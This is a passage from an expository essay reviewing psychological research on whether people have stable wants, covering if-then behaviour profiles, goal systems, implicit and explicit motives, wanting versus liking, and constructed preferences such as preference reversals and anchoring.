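| Friendly or helpful talk | .19 | .20 |

The researchers couldn't calculate a five-situation figure for physical aggression because children almost never hit anyone after an adult had praised them. The last two figures in the right-hand column are small enough to be due to chance. The other figures in that column are perhaps the best evidence in the study, since they show that children responded in their own ways even to different kinds of unpleasant treatment.

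These are averages, and individual children varied widely. The first child described above had a stability of .89 and the second .49. An average of .47 also means that much of a typical profile did not repeat. Mischel accepts that much of the variation between situations is random, and claims only that there are some stable patterns within it. The sample is another limitation, because children in treatment for aggression may react more distinctively to warnings and teasing than other children do.

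There is some evidence from adults. Mischel and Shoda reanalysed observations of 63 college students' conscientiousness in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who thought they were consistently conscientious were no more consistent across settings than the others. But their if-then profiles had an average stability near .5, while the profiles of students who thought they were inconsistent had almost none. So when Anna says she is consistent about food, she may be right in the sense that she is always strict at home and always relaxed at parties.

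The camp observers recorded the children's behaviour, not their goals. A child who insults friendly peers might want to be alone, or might want friends but expect a trick. Both explanations fit the profile, so a camp counsellor couldn't tell from it which the child wants.

### The same average from opposite profiles

Mischel illustrates what an average hides with two people who are equally aggressive overall. One bullies those below him and is charming to those above, while the other does the reverse. Suppose, similarly, that an observer rates how assertive Ben and Carla are in meetings, from 1 to 10. Ben scores 3 with his superiors and 9 with his peers, and Carla scores 9 with her superiors and 3 with her peers.

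| | With superiors | With peers | Average, half of meetings with each | Average, four in five meetings with superiors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 3 | 9 | 6.0 | 4.2 |
| Carla | 9 | 3 | 6.0 | 7.8 |

If Ben and Carla each have as many meetings with superiors as with peers, their average assertiveness is the same. They would get the same score on a personality test that measured only the average, although they behave differently in both kinds of meeting. If both then move to jobs where four meetings in five are with superiors, Carla's average will be almost twice Ben's. Someone who compared only the averages would conclude that Ben had become timid and Carla bold, when neither had changed.

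The profiles also suggest different goals. Ben may want his superiors' approval and feel competitive towards his peers, while Carla may enjoy challenging authority or feel protective of colleagues at her own level. Mendoza-Denton and Mischel, in *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, found that observers who learned of someone's stable if-then pattern used it to infer the person's motives, and that these inferred motives shaped their judgements of the person's traits. Such inferences can be wrong. Ben might be quiet with his superiors simply because they know more about the subject than he does.

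### One activity, several goals

When a situation activates several goals at once, a person still has to choose one thing to do. In *A theory of goal-systems*, Kruglanski, Shah and colleagues (2002) describe how goals are connected to one another and to the means of reaching them. Thinking about fitness brings swimming to mind, and seeing a pool can bring fitness to mind. Competing goals inhibit each other, so when Anna is absorbed in meeting a deadline, she is less likely to think of exercise.

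Psychologists speak of equifinality when one goal has several means, as when Anna swims for exercise because she can no longer run. One means can also serve several goals, which they call multifinality. Walking with a colleague at lunchtime gives her both exercise and company.

This structure can make Anna's preferences between activities reverse while her goals stay the same. Suppose we score how well each activity serves her goals. Swimming scores 8 for health and 1 for company, while a walk with her colleague scores 5 and 6. On a Saturday after a week full of people, only the health goal is active, and she prefers swimming by 8 to 5. On a Monday after a lonely weekend, both goals are active, and if their scores add up, she prefers the walk by 11 to 9. She values each activity for the same reasons on both days, though an observer who knew only her choices might call her fickle. The numbers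 only show how a reversal can occur, and real goals may not add up so neatly.

*The quest for multifinality in goal pursuit*, a dissertation that Kruglanski supervised, predicts that people's preferences among means will be unstable, depending on which other goals are active. Having more goals should also leave fewer acceptable means. Someone who wants company as well as exercise, for example, has fewer options because most ways of exercising don't provide company. *The multifinality constraints effect* (Köpetz, Faber and colleagues, 2011) reports five experiments on this second prediction.

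Goal systems theory is compatible with the first view's claim that health is a lasting aim of Anna's. Health can remain in her network of goals for decades, with its connections intact, and still not influence what she does on a particular afternoon because a stronger goal is inhibiting it. The two views differ on how much the lasting aim explains. In goal systems theory, one can't predict what Anna will do from her concern for health without also knowing which other goals are active.

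### How much people vary in daily life

Researchers can study variation in everyday life by experience sampling, which means signalling people at intervals and asking what they are doing, feeling or trying to achieve. In 2001, William Fleeson used such reports to argue that a trait is best described as a distribution of behaviour. A fairly extraverted person is sometimes talkative and sometimes silent, but the average and spread of her behaviour over a few weeks are characteristic of her. Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later proposed that people's goals and interpretations of events explain much of this variation in a person's behaviour.

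Later studies confirm that people vary a lot from moment to moment. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* cites findings that 67 to 82 per cent of the variation in momentary personality states, such as how outgoing or organised someone is at the time, occurs within people. Differences between people account for the other 18 to 33 per cent.

People's goals for their own feelings are an example closer to motivation. In *Prohedonic Emotion Regulation Goals in Everyday Life*, participants reported whether they were trying to reduce bad feelings or increase good ones. They had both goals in 55 per cent of the surveys, only the first in 17 per cent, only the second in 10 per cent, and neither in the remaining 18 per cent. People differed widely in how often they had both, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. But differences between people accounted for only 16 per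 cent of the variation in how hard they tried to manage their feelings, and 25 per cent in how well they succeeded. How hard someone tries therefore depends mostly on the occasion.

Figures like these are weaker evidence for the second view than they may seem, because variation within people includes at least three things. Some of it is shared by nearly everyone, such as being more cheerful at parties than at funerals. Some is a person's own regular response to a kind of situation, which is what Mischel's theory is about. The rest is passing moods and measurement error. Any mixture of the three could produce a figure of 80 per cent within people. The camp study was more informative because it removed the shared variation and tested whether any of the remaining variation repeated itself.

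If Anna wants company at seven in the evening, the reason may be the people around her or simply the hour. *Time-of-day variation in motivation for everyday behaviors* therefore tracks how much people want to rest, be alone, socialise or exercise "right now" through the day, and separately records what they say they have just done. Another problem is that participants usually describe both the situation and their own motivation, so a bad mood can make both answers more negative. *Student motivation and instructional clarity* avoided this by coding the clarity of the teaching from filmed lectures and matching it to students' reports of their motivation at the time.

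Very few studies try to map one person's goals at a time. *Empirically Informed, Idiographic Networks of Concordant and Discordant Motives* used repeated reports from 51 people, mostly women in their early twenties, to build a separate network of supporting and conflicting motives for each person. Confidence and variety each appeared in 43 of the networks, and status in only one. This is about as close as anyone has come to mapping Anna's own goal system. But the study included people with as few as 12 assessments, which can give only a rough idea of how several motives are connected.

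### Averages over many occasions

Defenders of traits have a good reply to Mischel's low correlations. A single act is a poor measure of a trait, just as a single question is a poor test of mathematical ability. In 1979 Seymour Epstein showed that averages of people's behaviour over many occasions are very consistent.

The Spearman-Brown formula predicts this. If behaviour in any two situations correlates at r, then averages over two sets of k comparable situations should correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With Newcomb's correlation of .14 and 21 situations, the formula gives 2.94 / 3.80, or about .77. If he had watched the same boys in 21 more situations of the same kind, those who were more outgoing on average in the first set would mostly have been more outgoing in the second. The figures that disappointed him are therefore compatible with large and lasting differences between boys.

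In *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, Larsen reports the same contrast in everyday feelings. The data came from 42 people on 3,512 randomly chosen occasions, about 84 each. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's average levels tended to be highly stable over time and highly consistent across situations. Some people were also more consistent than others, so averages may be a reliable guide for some people but not for others.

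Mischel and Shoda accept all this and compare averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler and wetter than Los Angeles is useful, but a meteorologist who knew nothing else couldn't forecast tomorrow's weather. How useful an average is depends on the decision. A trustee dividing Anna's savings between travel and a pension needs to know what she wants over hundreds of occasions, while her friend at the party needs to know what she wants on that one occasion.

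Averaging also improves the measurement of profiles. The camp's figure of .47 for verbal aggression is the correlation between profiles based on each half of a child's encounters. By the same formula, profiles based on twice as many encounters should correlate at about .64. This rough estimate suggests that the profiles were unstable partly because each situation was observed too few times, which is what Epstein said about traits. People evidently have both stable averages and stable profiles. The objection refutes only the claim that there are no general tendencies, which Mischel didn't make, and not the claim that averages omit something regular.

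### A wish as a function of the situation

If the second view is right, someone acting on Anna's behalf would need a function from each situation to the goals she has in it and their strengths, rather than a single ranking of her aims. Eating cake at the office and refusing it at her parents' house would then be consistent, because both would follow from the same function.

This solution is too easy if every difference between occasions may count as a difference in the situation. No two occasions are exactly alike, so nobody could ever be inconsistent, and the function would only record what Anna had wanted so far, without predicting anything. To avoid this, researchers have to decide in advance which features count. The camp researchers chose two, whether an interaction was pleasant or unpleasant and whether it was with an adult or a child. Even then, the number of cases grows quickly as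 features are added. Ten features that can each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, and the camp observers needed about 167 hours per child to estimate profiles over five situations.

With well-chosen features, an observer can make predictions about situations he hasn't seen. If Anna wants to please people who have made something for her, her friend can guess how she will react to a hand-knitted scarf. But he is assuming that the scarf means the same to her as the cake, which he can't confirm from the cake alone. Mischel and Shoda add that a person's internal state differs each time she meets the same external situation, which limits how well anyone can predict her behavior from the outside. They also expect the network itself to change as she learns and develops.

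People encounter a narrow range of situations in ordinary life, partly because they choose their company. In *When traits meet the moment*, 69 per cent of the social interactions participants reported were with family, partners or friends, and only 8 per cent were with strangers. Participants generally wanted to approach the other person and seldom wanted to avoid them. Months of such reports might show very well what Anna wants among people she likes, but almost nothing about what she would want in a hospital or a courtroom, where she might most need someone to act for her.

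A perfect if-then profile also wouldn't settle which of Anna's goals to serve. It would predict both her request on Monday for fruit at Friday's party and her wish for cake when Friday comes. To choose between them, an assistant would need to know which situation Anna regards as the better one for deciding what she eats, and the profile doesn't contain that. If the assistant is an artificial system that she consults all day, its presence is a new feature of nearly every situation she is in, so observations of what she wanted before she had the assistant may not show what she will want with it.

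## The view that each person has two sets of motives

Both views so far assume that Anna has one set of motives, even if different situations bring out different parts of it. According to the third view, she has two sets, and only one appears in her own account of herself. She might sincerely call herself ambitious and choose a demanding career, yet get most of her pleasure at work from lunch with her colleagues. She could then keep getting promoted for years and wonder why it doesn't make her happier.

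From the 1950s, the American psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues measured people's motives from stories they made up about pictures. The results differed from what people said about themselves in questionnaires, and some psychologists concluded that one of the methods must be faulty. In *How do self-attributed and implicit motives differ?* (1989), McClelland, Koestner and Weinberger argued that both methods work, but that the stories measure implicit motives and the questionnaires measure explicit ones. Psychologists call both kinds motives because, as Thrash and Elliot (2002) point out, both energise and direct behaviour.

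Most of the research concerns three motives, which *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss and Köllner, 2021) defines by what a person enjoys. People with a strong achievement motive enjoy mastering difficult tasks, those with a strong affiliation motive enjoy close and friendly contact, and those with a strong power motive enjoy having an effect on other people. Power in this sense needn't involve giving orders, so a comedian may have as strong a power motive as a general.

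### How the two kinds differ

McClelland and his co-authors thought that implicit motives develop before a child can talk, through repeated experiences of pleasure and frustration. In their view, explicit motives develop later, through language, as children learn what their society expects and form a view of themselves. The evidence for this account is thin. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* (Denzinger and Brandstätter, 2018) describes a study in which McClelland and Pilon used interviews with mothers of five-year-olds and tested the children more than 25 years later. Children whose mothers had fed them on a schedule and toilet-trained them strictly tended to have a stronger implicit achievement motive, and those whose mothers had tolerated aggressive and sexual impulses tended to have a stronger power motive. But mothers also pass on their genes, which could account for some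 of these links. Researchers also disagree about whether the learning begins soon after birth or as late as the age of three, when most children can talk.

There is better evidence that the two kinds of motive respond to different cues. In a 1967 study that Schultheiss and Köllner describe, participants watched an experimenter who behaved in a friendly or an achievement-oriented way. Their stories then contained more of the matching themes, even when they couldn't hear what he said. Words alone seem to have less effect on implicit motives. When experimenters assigned participants a goal that involved power, the strength of their implicit power motive made a difference to how committed they were and how well they did only if they had first imagined in detail what pursuing the goal would be like.

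The two kinds of motive also predict different behaviour. McClelland and his co-authors expected implicit motives to show in what people do spontaneously over long periods, and explicit motives to show in their deliberate choices. In one experiment, people whose stories showed a strong achievement motive did better at arithmetic but were no more likely to volunteer to lead a group, while the reverse was true of people who described themselves as achievement-oriented. In another, the implicit achievement motive predicted how well participants did on a test of attention, and the explicit one predicted whether they chose to continue with it. When researchers filmed people talking to an experimenter, the implicit affiliation motive predicted smiling and other nonverbal signs of friendliness, and the explicit one predicted how much they said about themselves. Over longer periods, people with a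 strong implicit power motive are more likely to rise to the top of large companies.

Schultheiss and Köllner regard this division as a useful rule with exceptions, since both kinds of achievement motive sometimes affect the same performance. The pattern is still hard to explain if stories and questionnaires are two poor measures of one motive, because both should then weakly predict the same behaviour. But a sceptic could reply that writing a story resembles doing a test, and ticking a box resembles making a choice. The measures might then predict different things because they require different kinds of response, even if people have only one system of motives.

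### How to score a story

In the picture-story exercise, people write short stories about four to eight pictures, such as two women in a laboratory or a couple by a river. Suppose Anna looks at the laboratory picture for ten seconds and then has about four minutes to write. She produces this:

"Marta has run the test all week and is determined to make today's result more exact than the last. Ruth brings coffee, and they joke about the day the freezer broke. Then Marta goes upstairs to talk their boss into giving them another month."

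A trained scorer looks for particular kinds of imagery. Marta's determination to get a more exact result counts as achievement, because she is trying to meet a high standard. The coffee and jokes count as affiliation, and her attempt to persuade the boss counts as power, so Anna gets one point for each motive. The rules can be subtle. Help between friends counts as affiliation, but if Ruth had given Marta unsolicited advice, the scorer would have counted it as power.

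The scoring rules come from experiments. Researchers arouse a motive in one group but not in another, then ask both groups to write stories about the same pictures. Themes that are more common in the first group's stories become scoring categories. To develop the rules for power, for example, the psychologist David Winter compared stories written after charismatic speeches with stories written after travel reports.

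This procedure shows that the stories are sensitive to a motive that is active at the time. Concluding that someone who writes such stories without prompting has a strong lasting motive requires a further inference. Denzinger and Brandstätter describe studies in which people's power scores rose after they watched part of *The Godfather Part II*, and men's rose after they drank alcohol at a party or a bar. Anna's score might have been different if she had taken the test after an evening out.

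The scores are also based on small counts of images. For *Are Implicit and Explicit Motive Measures Statistically Independent?*, Schultheiss, Yankova and colleagues (2009) collected eight stories from each of 190 students. On average, a student's eight stories contained a total of 5.2 images of power, 5.6 of achievement and 6.7 of affiliation, with a standard deviation of about 3 for each. Two or three sentences could therefore move a student far up or down the ranking. Students who wrote more scored higher on all three motives, so the researchers adjusted the scores for length.

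### The correlation between stories and questionnaires

*Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples from 49 papers, with 6,151 people in total, to measure how closely people's story scores for a motive matched their self-descriptions. The main estimates exclude two samples from papers that had reported their results selectively, leaving up to 54 samples and 5,884 people.

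| Motive | Correlation, corrected for measurement error | 95% confidence interval | Correlation without that correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | .13 | .08 to .18 | .10 |
| Achievement | .14 | .08 to .20 | .11 |
| Affiliation | .12 | .05 to .18 | .09 |
| Power | .04 | −.06 to .13 | .03 |

Both sets of correlations allow for sampling error by giving larger samples more weight. The corrected set also allows for measurement error in the stories and questionnaires. The interval for power includes zero, so there may be no relationship for that motive. But it overlaps with the intervals for the other two motives, and Köllner and Schultheiss don't claim that power differs from them.

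A correlation of .13 means that the two measures share less than 2 per cent of their variation. Suppose Anna tells a friend that she is more achievement-oriented than most people, and he guesses that her implicit achievement motive is also above the median. If both scores follow a bell curve, he will be right about 54 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. But the two kinds of motive don't conflict in everyone, since about half of people are on the same side of the median on both measures, even if only by chance.

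Older papers found higher correlations, but by about 2000 the trend had fallen until it was indistinguishable from zero. Köllner and Schultheiss suspect that early researchers hoped to replace the laborious stories with questionnaires, and published the studies in which the two agreed. Later researchers could have had the opposite bias, because many expected no correlation. Köllner and Schultheiss think this unlikely, though Schultheiss is one of the main defenders of the two-system view.

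They also found no sign that the two measures agree better in older samples, which one would expect if people learned about their implicit motives from experience. But 47 of the 56 samples consisted of students, so the evidence about older people is limited.

### Whether unreliable stories explain the low correlation

If people's story scores were mostly noise, they couldn't correlate strongly with anything. Köllner and Schultheiss corrected for error in the story scores, but they estimated reliability (.86 on average) from how well scorers agreed with each other, which doesn't capture how much a person's stories change from day to day. Two scorers can agree perfectly that Anna's story contains one image of power, but she might write a quite different story the next day.

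Retests are a better guide to this problem. According to Schultheiss and Köllner, story scores correlate with retest scores at .71 after a day, .60 after a week, .52 after a month and .37 after a year. We can repeat the correction for measurement error using these figures, along with the uncorrected correlation of .095 and the questionnaires' average reliability of .75.

| Assumed reliability of the stories | Corrected correlation |
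|---|---|
| .86 (agreement between scorers) | .12 |
| .71 (retest after a day) | .13 |
| .60 (retest after a week) | .14 |
| .37 (retest after a year) | .18 |

The first figure is slightly below the published .13 because Köllner and Schultheiss corrected each study separately. The last figure is too high, since some people's motives really change in a year, but it is still only .18. For the true correlation to be .50, the reliability of the stories would have to be about .05. Unreliability therefore can't explain why the two measures correlate so weakly.

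If we treat the one-day figure of .71 as the reliability of the test, Spearman's correction raises the one-year correlation from .37 to about .52 (.37 / .71). The Berkeley students' ratings of their life goals correlated more highly, at .70 to .89 from one college year to the next. So the motives that are supposed to date from infancy appear to be less stable than the goals that people report. Denzinger and Brandstätter reviewed studies of training, ageing and change over time, and conclude that implicit motives adapt to circumstances much as other personality traits do, although the studies disagree about the direction of change.

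Defenders of the stories have two explanations for why the stories are inconsistent. One is that writing about a motive partly satisfies it, so someone who has just described a triumph is less likely to describe another. Tests of this idea have had mixed results. The other is that people have if-then profiles of the kind Mischel and Shoda described. Anna may write about friendship whenever she sees a couple and about success whenever she sees a laboratory. In one study, people's profiles across the pictures were moderately stable over two weeks, and a later study found the same over 18 months. If this explanation is right, implicit motives also depend on the situation, so the second and third views are compatible.

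### Whether the two methods ask about different things

The low correlation could also arise because the questionnaires and the stories differ in content. A typical questionnaire asks whether someone generally likes to control others, while the stories are about particular scenes, and scorers also count attempts to impress people or make them laugh. For a fairer test, Schultheiss and colleagues wrote a questionnaire that covered the same themes as the story scoring. The 190 students looked at the eight pictures again, imagined being one of the people in each, and said whether 14 statements described what they would think, feel, want or try to do.

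The correlations with the stories were still only .18 for power, .11 for achievement and .12 for affiliation. Only the correlation for power was statistically significant, and a joint test of all three motives showed no reliable overlap. Schultheiss and colleagues concluded that the two measures really are independent.

Their own figures make the test less decisive than this suggests. The new questionnaire also correlated weakly with a standard questionnaire, at .14 for achievement and .08 for affiliation, about as low as its correlations with the stories. The students endorsed so many of the achievement statements (33 out of 40 on average) that their scores had little room to differ. The evidence is better for power, where the new questionnaire correlated at .20 and .23 with standard scales for dominance and aggression. The two questionnaires also overlapped reliably overall, though some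 of the overlap was between different motives.

Thrash, Elliot and Schultheiss had earlier matched questions about achievement to the content scored in the stories, and found signs of closer agreement. Köllner and Schultheiss report that later studies did not replicate this. Mismatched questions may therefore make agreement look slightly lower than it is, but nobody has yet found a way of asking people about their motives that reliably reproduces their story scores.

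### When goals don't fit implicit motives

Studies disagree about whether people choose goals that suit their implicit motives, which they may be unable to describe. *Motives and goals* (Schultheiss, 2021) reports that in the first study, Emmons and McAdams asked 72 students to list what they were striving for and found correlations of .37 to .41 between the students' goals and their story scores. A second study used the same methods with 101 students and found correlations between −.07 and .18. A third, with 309 students, found no correlation above .10, even though it took account of how committed the students were to each goal.

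How well people's goals fit their implicit motives matters for their happiness. Brunstein, Grässmann and Schultheiss (1998), in *Personal Goals and Emotional Well-Being*, followed 127 German students for four months. Each student wrote stories about pictures and listed four goals for the semester, two about achievement or influence and two about relationships. Students who were committed to goals that fitted their implicit motives, and who had a good chance of reaching them, felt better as the semester went on. Students who were strongly committed to goals that did not fit tended to feel worse.

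Schultheiss summarises seven studies of this kind, with more than 600 participants in Germany and the United States. People who made good progress on goals that fitted were happier and had fewer symptoms of depression than people who made little, but progress on goals that did not fit made no difference. In the three studies that allow a direct comparison, the correlation between progress and well-being was about .50 for fitting goals and zero for the others.

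Participants rated their own progress and mood, and a cheerful student may overestimate her progress. But this should happen with all her goals, so it can't easily explain why the correlation appears only for goals that fit. A more serious limitation is that the students chose their own goals. Perhaps parents pressure some students into unsuitable goals, and that pressure makes the students unhappy. Schultheiss also worked on most of these studies, so confirmation from unconnected researchers would be worth more than another study of the same kind.

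Even if the finding is right, it doesn't follow that people should give up goals that bring them no pleasure. Schultheiss thinks motives are about pleasure, whereas goals give people a sense of purpose and make them reliable members of a group. If Anna looks after her sick father, she may get little enjoyment from doing it well but still be sure she wants to do it.

### Wanting something and liking it

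The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson proposed a different division, between wanting a reward and liking it. Liking is the pleasure of getting the reward, and wanting is the motivation that makes an animal notice signs of the reward and work to obtain it. The two usually go together, because animals come to want what they have liked before.

Berridge and Robinson separated wanting a reward from liking it by interfering with dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain that many scientists had thought produced pleasure. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. Yet when experimenters put sugar solution in their mouths, the rats licked their lips just as normal rats do. In a later experiment, mice with unusually high levels of dopamine ran faster towards a sweet reward, but their facial reactions gave no sign that they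 enjoyed it more.

The human evidence comes mainly from illness and addiction. Some people with Parkinson's disease begin to gamble or shop compulsively when they take drugs that act like dopamine, and stop when they come off the drugs. People with an addiction can crave a drug intensely long after it stops giving them much pleasure. Berridge and Robinson propose that this happens because repeated use makes the brain's wanting system more sensitive to the drug and its cues, without a similar change in liking.

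Schultheiss and Köllner use the distinction to explain implicit motives. In their model, a motive determines how much someone likes a kind of experience, and that liking then shapes what she pays attention to and works for. In one test of the first step, researchers used sensors to record activity in the muscles people use to smile and frown. People whose stories contained more affiliation reacted more positively to pictures such as a family out for a walk, but not to pictures of achievement or power. To test the second step, researchers let people choose between two keys, one always followed by a dominant face and the other by a submissive face. People with a stronger implicit power motive chose the submissive-face key more often.

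It's less clear how far the distinction applies to ordinary goals. A rat's reaction to sugar takes a second or two and is easy to film, but there is no equivalent reaction to measure for finishing a degree or saving for a pension. Wanting in Berridge and Robinson's sense is also a pull triggered by a cue, such as the smell of cake, and Anna can be committed to losing five kilos without feeling any such pull. Schultheiss cites a review of brain-imaging studies that found that thinking about personal goals consistently activates areas involved in self-knowledge, but not the areas most closely linked to reward. Goals may therefore depend on something besides the system that Berridge and Robinson studied in rats.

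The distinction applies more directly to desires. Anna may reach for a third slice of cake and enjoy it much less than the first. Her friend would be right that she wants it, in that it attracts her, but wrong to infer that it will please her. This problem differs from the one McClelland described because it can arise within a single motive.

### Two true answers

Suppose Anna's firm offers to put her in charge of a department. She has worked towards this for five years and says she wants it. But her stories, and the evenings she spends absorbed in difficult technical problems, suggest a strong implicit achievement motive. People with that motive often do badly as managers, because they have to delegate the work they would enjoy mastering themselves. Anna wants to run the department in the sense that she is committed to it, and she also wants to solve hard problems herself in the sense that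 doing so attracts and rewards her. Learning more about her need not show that either description is mistaken.

Her implicit motive directs her attention to hard problems and leads her to put effort into them without deciding to. In everyday speech, we would usually say that someone who behaves like this wants to do the work, even if she denies it. This is a reason to count the implicit motive as a wish too, and not merely as a fact about what would make her happy, like the needs in self-determination theory.

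Her friend also cannot assume that the implicit motive is the real one just because she is unaware of it. It is no more stable than her goals, as far as anyone can measure, and she has never endorsed it. He could tell her what he has noticed and let her decide. If she still takes the job, she may have misjudged what she will enjoy, or she may care more about the purpose it gives her than about the pleasure. If he had to choose for her without asking, the theory would help him predict how she would feel in each job, but he would still have to decide how much weight to give her enjoyment against her commitment.

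## The view that preferences are formed when people are asked

The first three views assume that when Anna's friend asks whether she wants the cake or the apple, he is asking about something that already exists. According to the fourth, the way he asks may help produce the preference she reports.

Slovic argues that people facing a difficult decision construct a preference on the spot rather than consult a "master list" of preferences. He introduces this view with a joke that Tversky and Thaler told about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, and resembles a psychologist who thinks people have values and report them with some error, as they might report their temperature. The second calls them as they are, and resembles one who thinks people know their values as they know the multiplication table. The third, whom Slovic sides with, says "they ain't nothing till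 I call them".

Payne, Bettman and Johnson, whose work Slovic draws on, describe an "adaptive decision maker" who chooses a method to suit the task. If Anna is comparing two flats, she might look only at the rent, ignore whatever the flats have in common, or search for one good reason to reject the first. These methods can favour different flats, and her choice of method may depend on how much time she has and how the agent asks the question. Simon (2008) adds that people often change their preferences while deciding.

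Slovic limits his claim to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs, homes or surgical treatments. He doesn't suggest that Anna has to work out from scratch whether she likes chocolate. The cognitive scientist Nick Chater goes much further in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*, which argues that nobody has a hidden store of wants to consult. He compares real people to Tolstoy's Anna Karenina. It makes no sense to ask what the character really wanted beyond what Tolstoy wrote, and Chater thinks a living person's account of her motives is also invented, though constrained by her memories of earlier inventions. If he is right, Anna makes up even "I want to be healthy" each time she says it, and it sounds the same every year because she remembers saying it before.

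### Two bets worth the same on average

The best-known evidence for Slovic's view comes from gambling. In one pair of bets that Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave to students, the likely bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost exactly the same on average:

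- Likely bet: .99 × $4 − .01 × $1 = $3.95
- Long shot: .33 × $16 − .67 × $2 = $3.94

Participants first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and put a price on each. Someone who prefers the likely bet should give it the higher price, because both answers are supposed to reflect how much she values the bets. The table shows the results of three experiments.

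| | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Pairs of bets | 6 | 49 | 6 |
| Price requested | Lowest selling price | Highest buying price | Lowest selling price |
| Bets really played | No | No | Yes |
| Chose the likely bet | 51% | 53% | 57% |
| Priced the long shot higher | 88% | 61% | 70% |
| Priced the long shot higher after choosing the likely bet | 83% | 51% | 56% |
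| Priced the likely bet higher after choosing the long shot | 6% | 27% | 11% |

The second-to-last row shows what psychologists call preference reversals. In the first experiment, 73 per cent of the students reversed every time they had chosen the likely bet. They rated their preferences as fairly strong on average, and just as strong when they reversed as when they didn't, so they weren't simply indifferent. The third experiment was small, but each student made every decision three times, with reminders of their earlier answers before the third, and then played for money on a roulette wheel.

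In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino. For one typical pair, gamblers chose the two bets about equally often. But 87 per cent of those who chose the likely bet wanted more money for the long shot than for the bet they had chosen.

### Why prices depend on the payoff

Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods for the two tasks. To price a bet, people start with the amount they could win, which is already in dollars, and lower it to account for the chance of losing. They usually don't lower it enough. This hardly matters for the likely bet, because $4 is already close to what the bet is worth, but for the long shot they would have to come down from $16 to about $4. On average, students in the first experiment priced the long shots $3.56 above their average value and the likely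 bets 7 cents below it. If Anna's prices for the pair above were off by the same amounts, she would ask for $7.50 for the long shot and $3.88 for the likely bet.

Anna has no such starting point when she chooses between two bets. She can compare them on any feature, and a 99 per cent chance of winning is attractive. One student told the experimenters that he had looked at the odds when choosing but, when bidding, at the points he could win, which gave him "two different perspectives on the problem".

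Slovic describes several later tests of this explanation. In one, participants had to move a computer mouse to see each figure, so researchers could time how long they looked at it. Participants whose preferences reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing. In another, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent when the prizes were things like a cinema pass or a restaurant dinner, which are harder to translate into a price than dollar amounts. Reversals also occur when no chance is involved. Offered $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, 74 per cent of participants chose the earlier payment, but 75 per cent put a higher price on the later one.

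Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman asked whether people who reverse their preferences have circular ones, like the stamp collector. For each pair of bets, they also had participants choose between each bet and a sum of cash. Only 10 per cent of the reversals involved circular choices. Most arose because people had overpriced the long shot. Someone who said she wouldn't sell it for less than $7.50 might well choose $6 in cash over the bet.

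Choices are biased too, so ignoring the prices and trusting the choices would not solve the problem. In another study, participants considered two road-safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent picked the one that saved more lives. Others filled in a missing figure, such as a cost, to make the programmes equally attractive, and their figures implied that only 4 per cent of them would have picked that programme. Slovic and his co-authors think that choosing encourages people to look for a reason they can defend, such as saving more lives. Filling in a figure makes them weigh lives against money. A government trying to follow the public's wishes would therefore pick a different programme depending on which question it asked.

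### Prices that follow a social security number

If people form preferences while answering, an irrelevant number might influence those preferences. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. They had a reason to answer honestly because a random device could make them buy a product based on their answers. The table compares the fifth of students with the lowest numbers to the fifth with the highest.

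| Product | Average price, lowest numbers | Average price, highest numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

The students' social security numbers influenced their prices, though the numbers have no bearing on how much someone will enjoy a keyboard. Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a student begins with a wide range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the average wine. If her number is 25 and she happens to accept that price, she has set a precedent. She then has to price the rare wine above $25, and anyone who saw only her later answers would think she had known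 all along how much she valued each wine.

The same team ran further experiments with an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price to remember. In one, 132 participants heard the sound for 30 seconds. Some then said whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and the others whether they would for 50 cents. Afterwards the first group asked for 40 cents on average to hear such sounds, and the second asked for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds. The gap did not close over nine rounds, even though everyone had heard the sound they were pricing.

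In another of these experiments, with 90 students, those with higher social security numbers again demanded more money ($5.76 on average, against $3.55). But when the students ranked the sound among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, the number made no detectable difference. They seem to have had a fairly settled view of how bad the sound was, but not of how much money to ask for hearing it.

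Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, report three studies in which some people seemed to have no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If that is typical of unfamiliar experiences, people's order of preference is less reliable than the ranking of annoyances suggests.

Researchers disagree about how well the effect on prices replicates. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One swallow doesn't make a summer*, repeated one of the experiments and argued for caution about surprising first findings. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied on the blog Data Colada, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new results agreed with the original and that the replicators had mistaken them for a failure to replicate. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*,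 write that irrelevant numbers reliably influence people's estimates of facts, but that studies of preferences have had inconsistent results.

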